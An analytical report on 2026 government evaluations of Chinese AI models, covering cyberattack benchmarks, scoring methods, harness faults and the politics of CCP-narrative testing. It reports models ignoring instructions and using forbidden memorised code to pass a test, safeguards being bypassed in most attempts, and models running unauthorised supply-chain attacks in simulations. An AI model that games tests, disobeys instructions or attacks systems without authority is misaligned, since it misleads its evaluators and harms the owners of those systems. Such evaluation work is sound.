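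Kimi K3 did not reach the highest level on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20. The institutes had switched off the American developers' outer safeguards for this test, so the figure reflects those models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

The contrast between 0 and 20 makes the gap look wider than it does in the full results, because it ignores partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32% with the lower levels included, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview in CAISI's own July report. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, which scored 24% in the joint assessment and 21% in CAISI's report.

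The institutes also let the models loose on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The average progress over repeated attempts was:

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| Most capable American models | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, poorly defended company network by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so a well-protected company would be a harder target. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the attack.

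### GLM-5.3 changes the picture

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, three weeks after the Kimi K3 assessment. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and found it to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking, according to the Anthropic study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

On ExploitBench, CAISI gave GLM-5.3 about 9.8 points out of 16, or 61%, nearly twice Kimi K3's score. CAISI let the model try each task three times and counted the best attempt, which tends to raise the result. Japan's AI Safety Institute allowed one attempt per task. Its findings of 30 October, as described in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), came after it had corrected the settings of its evaluation harness:

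| Model | Average score, out of 16 | Tasks at the top level, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 |

The Japanese institute's top level is slightly broader than the one in the Kimi K3 test. GLM-5.3 could run any code on the target in seven of the eight tasks, which Kimi K3 had never done. It also did better than Opus 4.8, a publicly released American model from Anthropic. CAISI had recorded a somewhat higher score of 38% for Opus 4.8 in July, with the model's outer safeguards off, but that is still well below GLM-5.3's 52% in Japan.

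The test runs one part of Chrome on its own, without the other protections that normally surround it, so these results don't mean that GLM-5.3 can break into any computer running Chrome. The flaws were also already public, so the test does not show that the model can discover new ones.

GLM-5.3 also cost less than Opus 4.8 to reach the lowest level on a task, at an estimated $3.70 compared with $7.26, even though it used more tokens.

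Z.ai wrote on the model's page, *GLM-5.3*, that it had started from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text. The company added that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 was therefore a poor guide to the model Z.ai released a month later. HCSEC had faced a similar difficulty with new versions of Huawei's software.

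A private test suggested that GLM-5.3 has a more modest ability to carry out a whole attack. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that the security research firm Irregular found the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions.

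Z.ai and Anthropic disagree about GLM-5.3's safeguards. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai said it had added several layers of protection, including systems that screen risky requests and training to reject malicious tasks. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this result, but it is consistent with what CAISI and UK AISI found in GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Users who download the model's weights can also run it without Z.ai's screening systems.

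The change also affected how readers would interpret the institutes' cyber scores. In 2025 NIST had counted weak results on cyber tasks among DeepSeek's shortcomings, whereas GLM-5.3 caused concern because its results were strong. In early December 2026, NIST listed no assessment of a newer Chinese model.

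## How reliable are the measurements of Chinese models?

The tests reliably show that leading Chinese models trailed the best American ones, but they don't reliably show by how many months. CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 was eight months behind depends heavily on a few benchmarks, and another group published an estimate half as large in the same month. Faults in the test software can distort results even more. In Japan, one fault lowered a model's measured score by more than 90% until the testers found it.

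### How CAISI scores a model

A plain average of benchmark results would be misleading, because some benchmarks are much harder than others and not every model takes all of them. CAISI therefore uses a method based on item response theory, which researchers developed for exams. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together.

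Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty and approaches 100% as ability rises further above it. A computer finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the recorded successes and failures. The DeepSeek V4 assessment used data from 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

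CAISI publishes the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In May 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 1260 points and DeepSeek V4 had 800, which leads to the following comparison:

1. The gap is 1260 − 800 = 460 points.
2. Since 10^(460/400) is about 14, GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times V4's.
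3. On a task that V4 solves half the time, V4's odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve it 14 times out of 15, or about 93% of the time.

The same gap implies that GPT-5.5 has a 61% chance of solving a harder task that V4 solves 10% of the time, and a 99% chance of solving an easy one that V4 solves 90% of the time.

Average scores make the gap between V4 and GPT-5.5 look smaller. If V4 solved three benchmark tasks 99%, 50% and 1% of the time, it would average 50%. The formula would give GPT-5.5 an average of only 69%, because it would have almost no room to improve on the easy task and would still usually fail the hard one.

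The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability at every task. CAISI chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well, but V4 was much closer to the American models in mathematics than in programming. The formula also treats every task as either solved or failed, but PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, gives partial credit. CAISI does not explain in its published method how it handled partial credit.

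### From points to months

CAISI measured the gap in months by finding an older American model with about the same ability as V4. That model was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. CAISI also drew a trend line for each country through its frontier models, meaning those that beat every earlier model from the same country. The American line was roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

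The stated margin of error for V4's score is 28 points either way. The American frontier rose by roughly 460 points in the eight months or so between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or nearly 60 points a month, so 28 points correspond to about two weeks. That margin describes how well the formula fits the data. A different set of benchmarks could move the result by much more, as a comparison with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 shows. The figures are percentages:

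| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 | Opus 4.6 | Are the tasks public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 46 | 63 | No |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 44 | 60 | No |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32 (estimate) | 46 | Yes |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing programs) | 74 | 79 | Yes |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90 | 91 | Yes |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74 | 72 | Yes |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | Yes |
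| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96 | 94 | Yes |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97 | 92 | Yes |

V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks and was almost level on a fifth, yet its overall score was 199 points lower. Its leads were small, and its deficits on the first three benchmarks were large. CAISI also weights its five subject areas equally in the overall score, so ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning test V4 took, counts as much as the three mathematics tests together.

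On science and mathematics tests alone, V4 appears to have caught up with Opus 4.6. CAISI's broader mix of tests is more informative about general ability, partly because the mathematics tests had become too easy to separate strong models. But for a buyer who wants a mathematics tutor, the relevant measure is the mathematics results, not the overall score.

CAISI's July report left out ARC-AGI-2 and added ExploitBench, the test of building attacks on Chrome's program engine. It found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as a model released about six months earlier. The narrowing of the gap from eight months to six is weak evidence that China was catching up, because both the model and the set of tests had changed.

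Even two benchmarks on the same subject can rank models differently. Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model. GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher at finding and confirming flaws in code (84.5% against 83.8%) but much lower at turning flaws into working attacks (54.4% against 78.0%).

### Objections to the DeepSeek V4 assessment

Outsiders cannot check V4's results on the private tests, where it did badly. CAISI lists two held-out benchmarks, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, and says that a few third parties may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 tasks. V4 was also weak on hacking puzzles from a platform that Arizona State University developed, a benchmark that CAISI described as public in its July report.

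Private tests also guard against memorised answers, which can greatly affect results. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an experiment in which the security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can spot what has changed without understanding why the change is dangerous. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 repeatedly wrote out memorised code even though Irregular had forbidden it.

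Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code, so public tests may overstate the skill of American models too. Private tests measure skill more fairly, but readers have to trust whoever runs them.

On the other six public benchmarks, V4 came within eight percentage points of GPT-5.5. However, small differences near the top of a scale can be important. V4 got about 10% of the GPQA science questions wrong and GPT-5.5 about 4%, so V4 made more than twice as many mistakes.

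The hacking score has a more specific weakness. CAISI estimated it from a sample of the 285 puzzles but did not publish the sample size, and its July table gives a margin of error for every score except this one. Estimating a score from a sample is a normal use of item response theory, because a student's answers to some questions help predict their answers to others.

A UK AISI result makes it unlikely that the estimate is badly wrong. On 70 short hacking tasks, V4 was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older. V4 did worse in a simulated company network, where it fell below Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model than Opus 4.5.

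The cost comparison is the narrowest part of the assessment because it compares V4 with only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini. That model was a sensible match, with 749 points to V4's 800, but it cannot represent the whole American market. CAISI also left PortBench out of the comparison because CAISI's cost method could not handle partial credit, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini's run.

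The comparison covers only tasks that both models solved, so it ignores money spent on failures. If each attempt costs $1 and half succeed, each success costs about $2. This choice does not obviously favour the American side, since V4 was still cheaper on most benchmarks.

CAISI says it committed to the whole test suite in advance, which would answer the suspicion that it picked tests to make V4 look weak. The report contains no dated record that would let outsiders confirm this. One chart does select benchmarks by result, showing those that DeepSeek reported alongside those from CAISI's suite on which V4 lagged. However, the eight-month estimate uses the full suite.

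CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA result to rule out mistakes in setting up the model. This check is useful but limited, because GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions, while PortBench and the hacking puzzles require a model to use tools over many steps. A setup that works for single questions can still fail in longer tasks, as testers in Japan found.

### How Japan got 0.61 and then 8.34

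On 2 October 2026 Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that open-weight models had so far gained only a limited ability to build advanced attacks. It had compared GLM-5.2 with two of Anthropic's Opus models on the ExploitBench benchmark. GLM-5.3 was already out by then, and others had reported that it was much better at hacking, so the institute tested it on the same benchmark. 日本時事新聞 described the results.

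In ExploitBench, a model writes attack code and then calls a scoring tool, which runs the code and awards up to 16 points for what the code achieves. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points across the 41 tasks and scored on nine of them. The older GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80 points and scored on 37.

The institute checked the logs and found that GLM-5.3 never called the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks, so any working attack it wrote in those tasks received no credit. The logs also contained the model's reasoning for only 6.4% of its exchanges with the test software.

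That pointed to the evaluation harness, the software that gives the model its tasks and tools. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it acts, and each task allowed up to 300 exchanges. If the harness does not return the earlier reasoning, the model has to carry on without its own notes. The institute changed three settings, which controlled whether the harness:

- sent the model's earlier reasoning back with the next input;
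- included the reasoning it received in the text that the model works from;
- stated explicitly that the model should use its reasoning mode.

Calls to the scoring tool rose from 19 to 181, and every task received a score. GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34 points and GLM-5.2's to 3.37. GLM-5.3 reached the third of the benchmark's five levels or higher on 31 tasks, compared with five for GLM-5.2. Because the institute changed all three settings together, it could not tell how much each change had affected the results.

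The testers could easily see that something was wrong because GLM-5.3 did so much worse than its predecessor, GLM-5.2. If the fault had lowered GLM-5.3's score by only a third, the model would still have beaten GLM-5.2 comfortably, and the testers might never have looked at the logs. CAISI preserved the models' internal reasoning in its tests of V4 and GLM-5.2, so the same fault is less likely there.

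Other testers' results support the corrected figure. The table converts all the scores into percentages of the full 16 points:

| Tester | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's institute, original settings | 17.5 | 32.6 | 3.8 |
| Japan's institute, corrected settings | 21.0 | Not repeated | 52.1 |
| CAISI | 21.4 | 38.1 | About 61 |
| Z.ai | No figure | No figure | 54.4 |

Z.ai's result for GLM-5.3 is equivalent to 8.70 points, only 0.36 more than the Japanese result. CAISI's result is higher, at roughly 9.8 points, but it counts the best of three attempts. A model that succeeds in half its attempts at a task has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three, so the two results need not conflict.

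The comparison with Opus 4.8 is less certain because the institute did not retest that model with the new settings, but CAISI's score for it supports the same ranking. The institute also warned that GLM-5.3's training data might have included published analyses of the flaws, or even finished attack code.

When government testers checked individual scores reported by the developers, they got the same or similar results. CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores and two of Z.ai's for GLM-5.2, and Japan's result on ExploitBench was close to Z.ai's. The larger disagreement was over which benchmarks should count.

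### Why the estimates of the gap differ

Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in AI, also estimates how far open-weight models trail closed ones. It combines benchmark results in an index of overall ability and has a separate index for hacking. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, used the hacking index for GLM-5.3. The main estimates from 2026 are:

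| Source | Comparison | Ability | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 with American models | Overall | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May | Leading open-weight models with closed ones, average since January | Overall | 4 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 with American models | Overall | About 6 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 with American models | Hacking | About 4 |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 with closed models | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
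| Lee and Barry, October | GLM-5.3 with closed models | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The July figures for CAISI follow from the release dates of GLM-5.2 and the American models that CAISI considered similar.

UK AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. GLM-5.2 matched a model four months older on the short tasks and one nearly seven months older in the simulated network. The institute considered the network result weaker evidence because it came from fewer tests. It also thought it had slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

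The two groups may have measured a similar difference in ability, even though their overall estimates from May look hard to reconcile. Epoch AI put the average gap at 8 points on its own index, which it described as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI had placed V4 near GPT-5, and the strongest American model in its comparison was GPT-5.5.

The same gap in ability can correspond to different numbers of months, because progress is uneven. For example, if the best closed model scores 100 points in January and a new one scores 108 in May, an open-weight model that reaches 100 in May is eight points behind but only four months behind. If closed models had instead gained one point each month, an eight-point gap would equal eight months. Epoch AI also averaged several models, whereas CAISI's figure describes V4 and the trend among Chinese models.

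The measured gap between open-weight and frontier models also depends on the index used. The forum post *How far do open weights trail the frontier* redrew a chart of this gap using Epoch AI's index instead of Artificial Analysis's. The gap seemed to collapse at the end of the original chart, and the new chart looked meaningfully different.

It is also unclear whether the gap is shrinking. UK AISI has the best evidence that it shrank in hacking, because its earlier tests found a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It warned that this narrowing did not show whether later open-weight models would match the large jumps Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an overall gap of about three months in October 2025, slightly less than the four months Epoch AI found in May 2026. Lee and Barry's longer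 estimate covers only hacking, so it does not extend that trend.

### What outsiders can repeat

Anyone who doubts a test of an open-weight model can download the same weights and repeat the test. The developer cannot refuse access. Testers also don't need to prove binary equivalence, as HCSEC spent years trying to do, because users run the same file that was tested. Irregular tested the officially released copy of GLM-5.3, and even a competitor such as Anthropic could examine the model, as Fasano and colleagues did.

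Repeating a test can be cheap. The Japanese institute put the usage fees for running GLM-5.3 on all 41 ExploitBench tasks at $679, according to 日本時事新聞, and the runs took about 74 hours in total. Outsiders can also design new tests. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

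Two testers with the same weights can still get different scores if they use different settings. CAISI found that its mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 fell by 5 to 10% without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. It also ran a compressed version of the model, because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its users, and checked that the compression did little harm. CAISI limits how much text a model may process on a task, so a model that needs many cheap tokens may reach the limit before it finishes. CAISI publishes these settings, so others can copy them or try different ones.

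Outside laboratories cannot access the private PortBench tasks. They can check GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score on the same weights, but they cannot fully check the American scores that determine how far behind GLM-5.2 is. CAISI measured the American models' ability using versions that lack outer safeguards and are not available to the public.

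## Do politics and double standards shape what is published about Chinese models?

Politics influenced which models CAISI tested, how ministers described the results and which results the public saw, but there is little sign that it changed the scores. The clearest double standard is CAISI's test for Chinese Communist Party narratives, which has no published American counterpart, although CAISI has reportedly stopped publishing its results.

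### The order to test Chinese models

The Trump administration made testing Chinese models official policy. The U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan*, issued on 23 July, told CAISI to study leading Chinese models and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of their "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". NIST lists wider duties for the center, including comparing American and "adversary" systems and tracking how widely people use foreign ones.

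Officials had begun such work before the plan appeared. Reuters' *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows* described a joint project of the State and Commerce departments that had tested Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek's R1. A State Department official said the departments might eventually publish the results to raise the alarm about slanted Chinese AI. So at least one official had a political use in mind before CAISI published anything. That is a reason to check the method carefully, but a study ordered for political reasons can still be accurate.

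Political control also kept unfavourable results about a Chinese model from the public. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former leader of the State Department's AI diplomacy recalls that the center tested R1 within a week of its release in January 2025. The results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them.

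### "American vs. adversary AI"

NIST's announcement of the DeepSeek results in September 2025 prominently quoted Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He called the work a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI", said that "American AI dominates" and concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Tom's Hardware reported that he repeated the warning on X, adding that letting adversaries control AI was a serious security risk.

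CAISI was more careful in its report. The trade publication MeriTalk quotes the report's disclaimer that including a model did not "assert their superiority over any other model". CAISI also wrote that its measurements had known methodological limitations. Lutnick claimed the general superiority that CAISI had disclaimed. His remark about foreign AI also went beyond the evidence, because CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company and none from France, Canada or any other foreign country.

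Politicians quickly used the report. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), Representative Darin LaHood hoped it would win votes for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Divyansh Kaushik of the consulting firm Beacon Global Strategies said the findings were "like Huawei on steroids".

CAISI's later announcements are plainer. Its December 2025 page on Kimi K2 Thinking has no statement from a minister. In May 2026 CAISI published a cost comparison that mostly favoured DeepSeek V4, which did not support Lutnick's case.

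### One week in July 2026

American officials used Kimi K3 to support quite different arguments within a week of its release:

- On 17 July David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called the model's high scores "concerning". Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that he blamed American rules and proposed rules for slowing the country down.
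- On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science policy director, said Moonshot had built the model by "distilling" Anthropic's Fable, which means training one model on another's answers. The Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology* reported the accusation.
- On 23 July CAISI and UK AISI published their joint assessment. Lutnick cited it on X as proof that the United States still led in frontier AI.

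Sacks and Lutnick could both have been right about the figures, because Sacks cited a web programming ranking and the institutes had tested only hacking. But Lutnick generalized from a preliminary result on hacking to AI as a whole.

The assessment did not help everyone in Washington who wanted to sound tough on China. In *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, Shen (2026) observed that it challenged Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese models. Three weeks later Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, drew the opposite lesson from it, stressing in a letter to Lutnick that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks (Khanna, 2026).

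### How the narrative test works

CAISI tests for Party narratives by asking models open-ended questions about China. The first version of the test had 190 questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI attaches "narrative flags" to the questions to identify Party talking points in the answers. A model's score is the average percentage of flagged talking points that its answers endorse. If a question had four flagged talking points and the answer endorsed one, the answer would score 25%.

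CAISI's results depend heavily on how it chose the flags. Some are easy to justify, since an answer that denies the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989 is false, but others are harder. In the earlier State and Commerce project, officials counted support for China's claims to disputed islands in the South China Sea as agreement with Beijing, and that dispute involves law as well as fact. CAISI did not explain in its two announcements how it selected the questions and flags, though in the second it referred readers to its full DeepSeek report for the method.

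The published results differ sharply by language. The first two rows come from Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, and the others from CAISI:

| Model | Version of the test | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| American reference models | First | 2 to 3% | 2 to 3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | First | 5% | 12% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Expanded | 7% | About 26% |
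| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Expanded | No figure | About 26% |

CAISI warned readers not to compare scores from the two versions, so the table does not show that Kimi K2 was worse than V3.1. Kimi K2 repeated very few talking points in Spanish and Arabic.

NIST's headline finding was that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The ratio is accurate, but DeepSeek V3.1 repeated only about one in twenty of the narratives in English. A Chinese speaker would see far more of them than an English speaker.

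The former State Department official claims in Just Security that CAISI found that this alignment deepened with every new Chinese model, in every language. CAISI's result for Kimi K2 does not support that. Kimi K2 scored about the same in Chinese as R1-0528, a model six months older, and CAISI called it "relatively uncensored" in English.

Other testers found less difference between languages. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen with more than 100 prompts. Their refusals and official phrases were almost identical in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese. The testers used the public chatbots, which may have filters that the downloadable weights lack.

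How a company hosts a model can greatly affect its answers. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models 100 questions on topics sensitive in China and measured how far each model's answers departed from those of the others. DeepSeek-R1 stood out in all ten categories, but the copy hosted by Amazon did not. The paper cautions that most of the comparison models were Western and that Asian ones might have given a different result. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself, so filters on DeepSeek's servers cannot explain the scores CAISI reported.

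### The case for the test

China openly requires its AI developers to follow the Party line. According to Reuters, Beijing polices their models' output for agreement with "core socialist values". CAISI therefore had good reason to check whether this policy also affects people abroad.

There is evidence that Chinese models repeat Party messages even on subjects that have little to do with China. The research institute CEIAS asked Chinese models about human rights, opposition movements and minorities in other countries. Kimi switched to Party messages in about a third of its answers on politically sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about a quarter. Some answers left out the other country entirely. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* describes tests in which developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove such material.

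The best argument for treating this as a security problem comes from the American company CrowdStrike. According to Just Security, CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned a topic the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. A programmer could therefore receive unsafe code without asking for a political opinion. The finding does not show that DeepSeek intended this, and it could be a side effect of training the model to avoid certain subjects.

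### No test for American narratives

Eric Hartford, a developer who makes uncensored versions of open models, called the DeepSeek report "a political hit piece disguised as science". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he complains, among other things, that NIST did not test American models for American bias. CAISI did put its questions to American models, but the questions were about Chinese official narratives, which American developers have no duty to promote. A test for American bias might ask about the case for invading Iraq in 2003, or about NSA surveillance.

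Hartford is less convincing on some other points. The report included an American open-weight model, gpt-oss, so the comparison was not only with closed products. Hartford is right that CAISI presented no evidence of a backdoor, but NIST did not say in its announcement that it had found one.

American officials have treated their own country's models as neutral. The State Department said in a cable reported by Satter (2026) that Chinese companies copying American models undid the mechanisms that kept the models "ideologically neutral". Yet in July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced output endorsing Hitler after Musk announced changes to it. MeriTalk pointed out that CAISI left Grok out of the DeepSeek comparison.

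American models can also repeat Chinese propaganda without any order from Beijing. Osmonbekov (2026) described research in which GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favorable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. A study in *Nature* found Chinese state media in AI training data. This material may also explain some of the gap between languages in CAISI's results, though American models' low scores suggest that its effect is small.

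The Action Plan does address bias in American models, but through a condition in government contracts rather than a published test like the one for Chinese models. It tells the government to buy only from developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", and President Trump signed an order requiring this the day the plan was released, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The plan also tells NIST to remove references to misinformation from its guidance on AI risk, while asking CAISI to look for Chinese propaganda.

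Independent researchers have tried fairer comparisons. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) pairs 32 prompts on subjects the Chinese Communist Party finds sensitive with similar prompts about other countries. For example, it matches the Tiananmen killings with the 1970 shootings at Kent State University, and the detention camps in Xinjiang with the American internment of people of Japanese descent. In 29 of the 32 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored the Chinese subject but not its parallel. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash answered all 64 prompts neutrally.

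A second test, *InfoOps Bench* (2026), used claims instead of questions. It asked 19 models for help with 50 factual statements critical of China and, for comparison, with harmless claims. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the harmless claims but only 18% of the critical ones. V4 Pro's compliance rate was 55 percentage points lower for the critical claims. Claude Opus 5 complied with more of the critical claims (83%) than the harmless ones (70%), so a bias in favor of China does not explain its refusals.

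Both experiments support CAISI's view that Chinese models censor particular subjects. They do not fully answer Hartford, because Americans freely criticise the Kent State shootings and the wartime internment. A test of American official narratives would need subjects on which the present government has a strong position.

CAISI may not publish more narrative results. Khanna complained in August 2026 that the center had stopped including them in its latest evaluations, and asked Lutnick whether it would test future models for propaganda at all. An agency determined to embarrass China would probably have kept publishing these results, since the narrative test is the only evaluation of Chinese models that the Action Plan specifically requests.

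### Named Chinese models, unnamed American ones

In the Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI named the two Chinese models but described the American models only as the most capable ones, so readers cannot tell which companies made them. Shen reports that these American models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to build browser attacks. That is more than twice Kimi K3's score.

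The omission matters because a high score with the outer safeguards off can mean that American developers are ahead, but it can also mean that they have built much more dangerous hacking tools and rely on safeguards to contain them. Lutnick mentioned only the first. The assessment also found that Kimi K3's safeguards worked poorly, but it has no such finding for the American models because their safeguards were off.

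Disabling the safeguards was still sound practice for measuring capability, because otherwise a model that refused a task would appear unable to do it. The institutes also disclosed that they had done this.

Nor is anonymity CAISI's normal practice, since it named the American models in both of its DeepSeek assessments.

UK AISI has a longer record of criticising named American products. The list of posts on AISI's website includes these from autumn 2026:

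- In simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install. It did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.
- Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued an attack of the same kind during one of the institute's own tests. The institute disclosed the incident and examined why the model had done it.

The former State Department official sees a double standard in the other direction and says China was given "a free pass". According to Just Security, UK AISI's publications covered only American systems until 2026, and Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to receive a separate assessment. A simpler explanation is that the institute focused on the most capable models and on companies that gave it access, and nearly all of those were American.

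The British institute usually compares open-weight models with closed ones, whereas CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones. The British grouping reflects a real difference in risk, because users can remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are published. It would also apply to an American open-weight model of the same ability. In practice, both approaches single out much the same models, since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

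### Who decides what CAISI publishes?

CAISI does not have to publish most of what it learns about American models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports agreements that let the center test American companies' models before and after release. Companies can fairly claim confidentiality for unreleased products. But in late 2024 the center's predecessor and UK AISI published joint assessments of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, so publication is possible.

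In June 2026 officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, links the instruction to fears that people could misuse advanced models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. On 30 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let publication resume. He gave the center's findings about DeepSeek as an example of its value, saying they helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

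CAISI published assessments of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 between July and September, so the pause only briefly stopped it from publishing on Chinese models.

The center's leadership was unstable at the same time. Khanna writes in his letter that the administration removed Collin Burns four days after he took over in April, and that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Khanna opposes the administration, but Budd's letter shows that Democrats were not the only ones concerned about political control of the center's publications.

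### Restrictions on DeepSeek's app

Several authorities acted against DeepSeek's app without waiting for a test of its models. NASA and the US Navy told staff not to use DeepSeek in early 2025 over national security concerns, according to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*. On 30 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data because it found the company's answers about that data insufficient. In June Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful because it sent users' data to China without the protection EU law requires.

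These decisions concern where the data goes and who can demand it, so CAISI's benchmark scores are irrelevant to them, and vice versa. Hartford accused NIST of blurring the difference between the two. CAISI's hijacking findings apply to anyone who builds an agent on the downloaded weights, but they are not evidence about how the app handles data.

The former State Department official would go further and use the Kaspersky ban as a precedent. Under this proposal, the Commerce Department could bar American firms from hosting models by developers with ties to the Chinese security services, including Moonshot if it proved to have such ties. The comparison with Kaspersky is strong for an app or a service run from China but weaker for downloaded weights, which, unlike antivirus software, need no daily updates. The official accepts that a ban could not recall weights already downloaded, and wants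 tests published before any restriction so that it does not look arbitrary.

### Replies from China

Chinese officials have mostly responded to the accusations of theft and the threats of sanctions, not to the test results. When Reuters asked about the State and Commerce project, Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Pengyu said China was building a system of AI governance with "distinct national characteristics", but did not discuss the memo. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not immediately reply.

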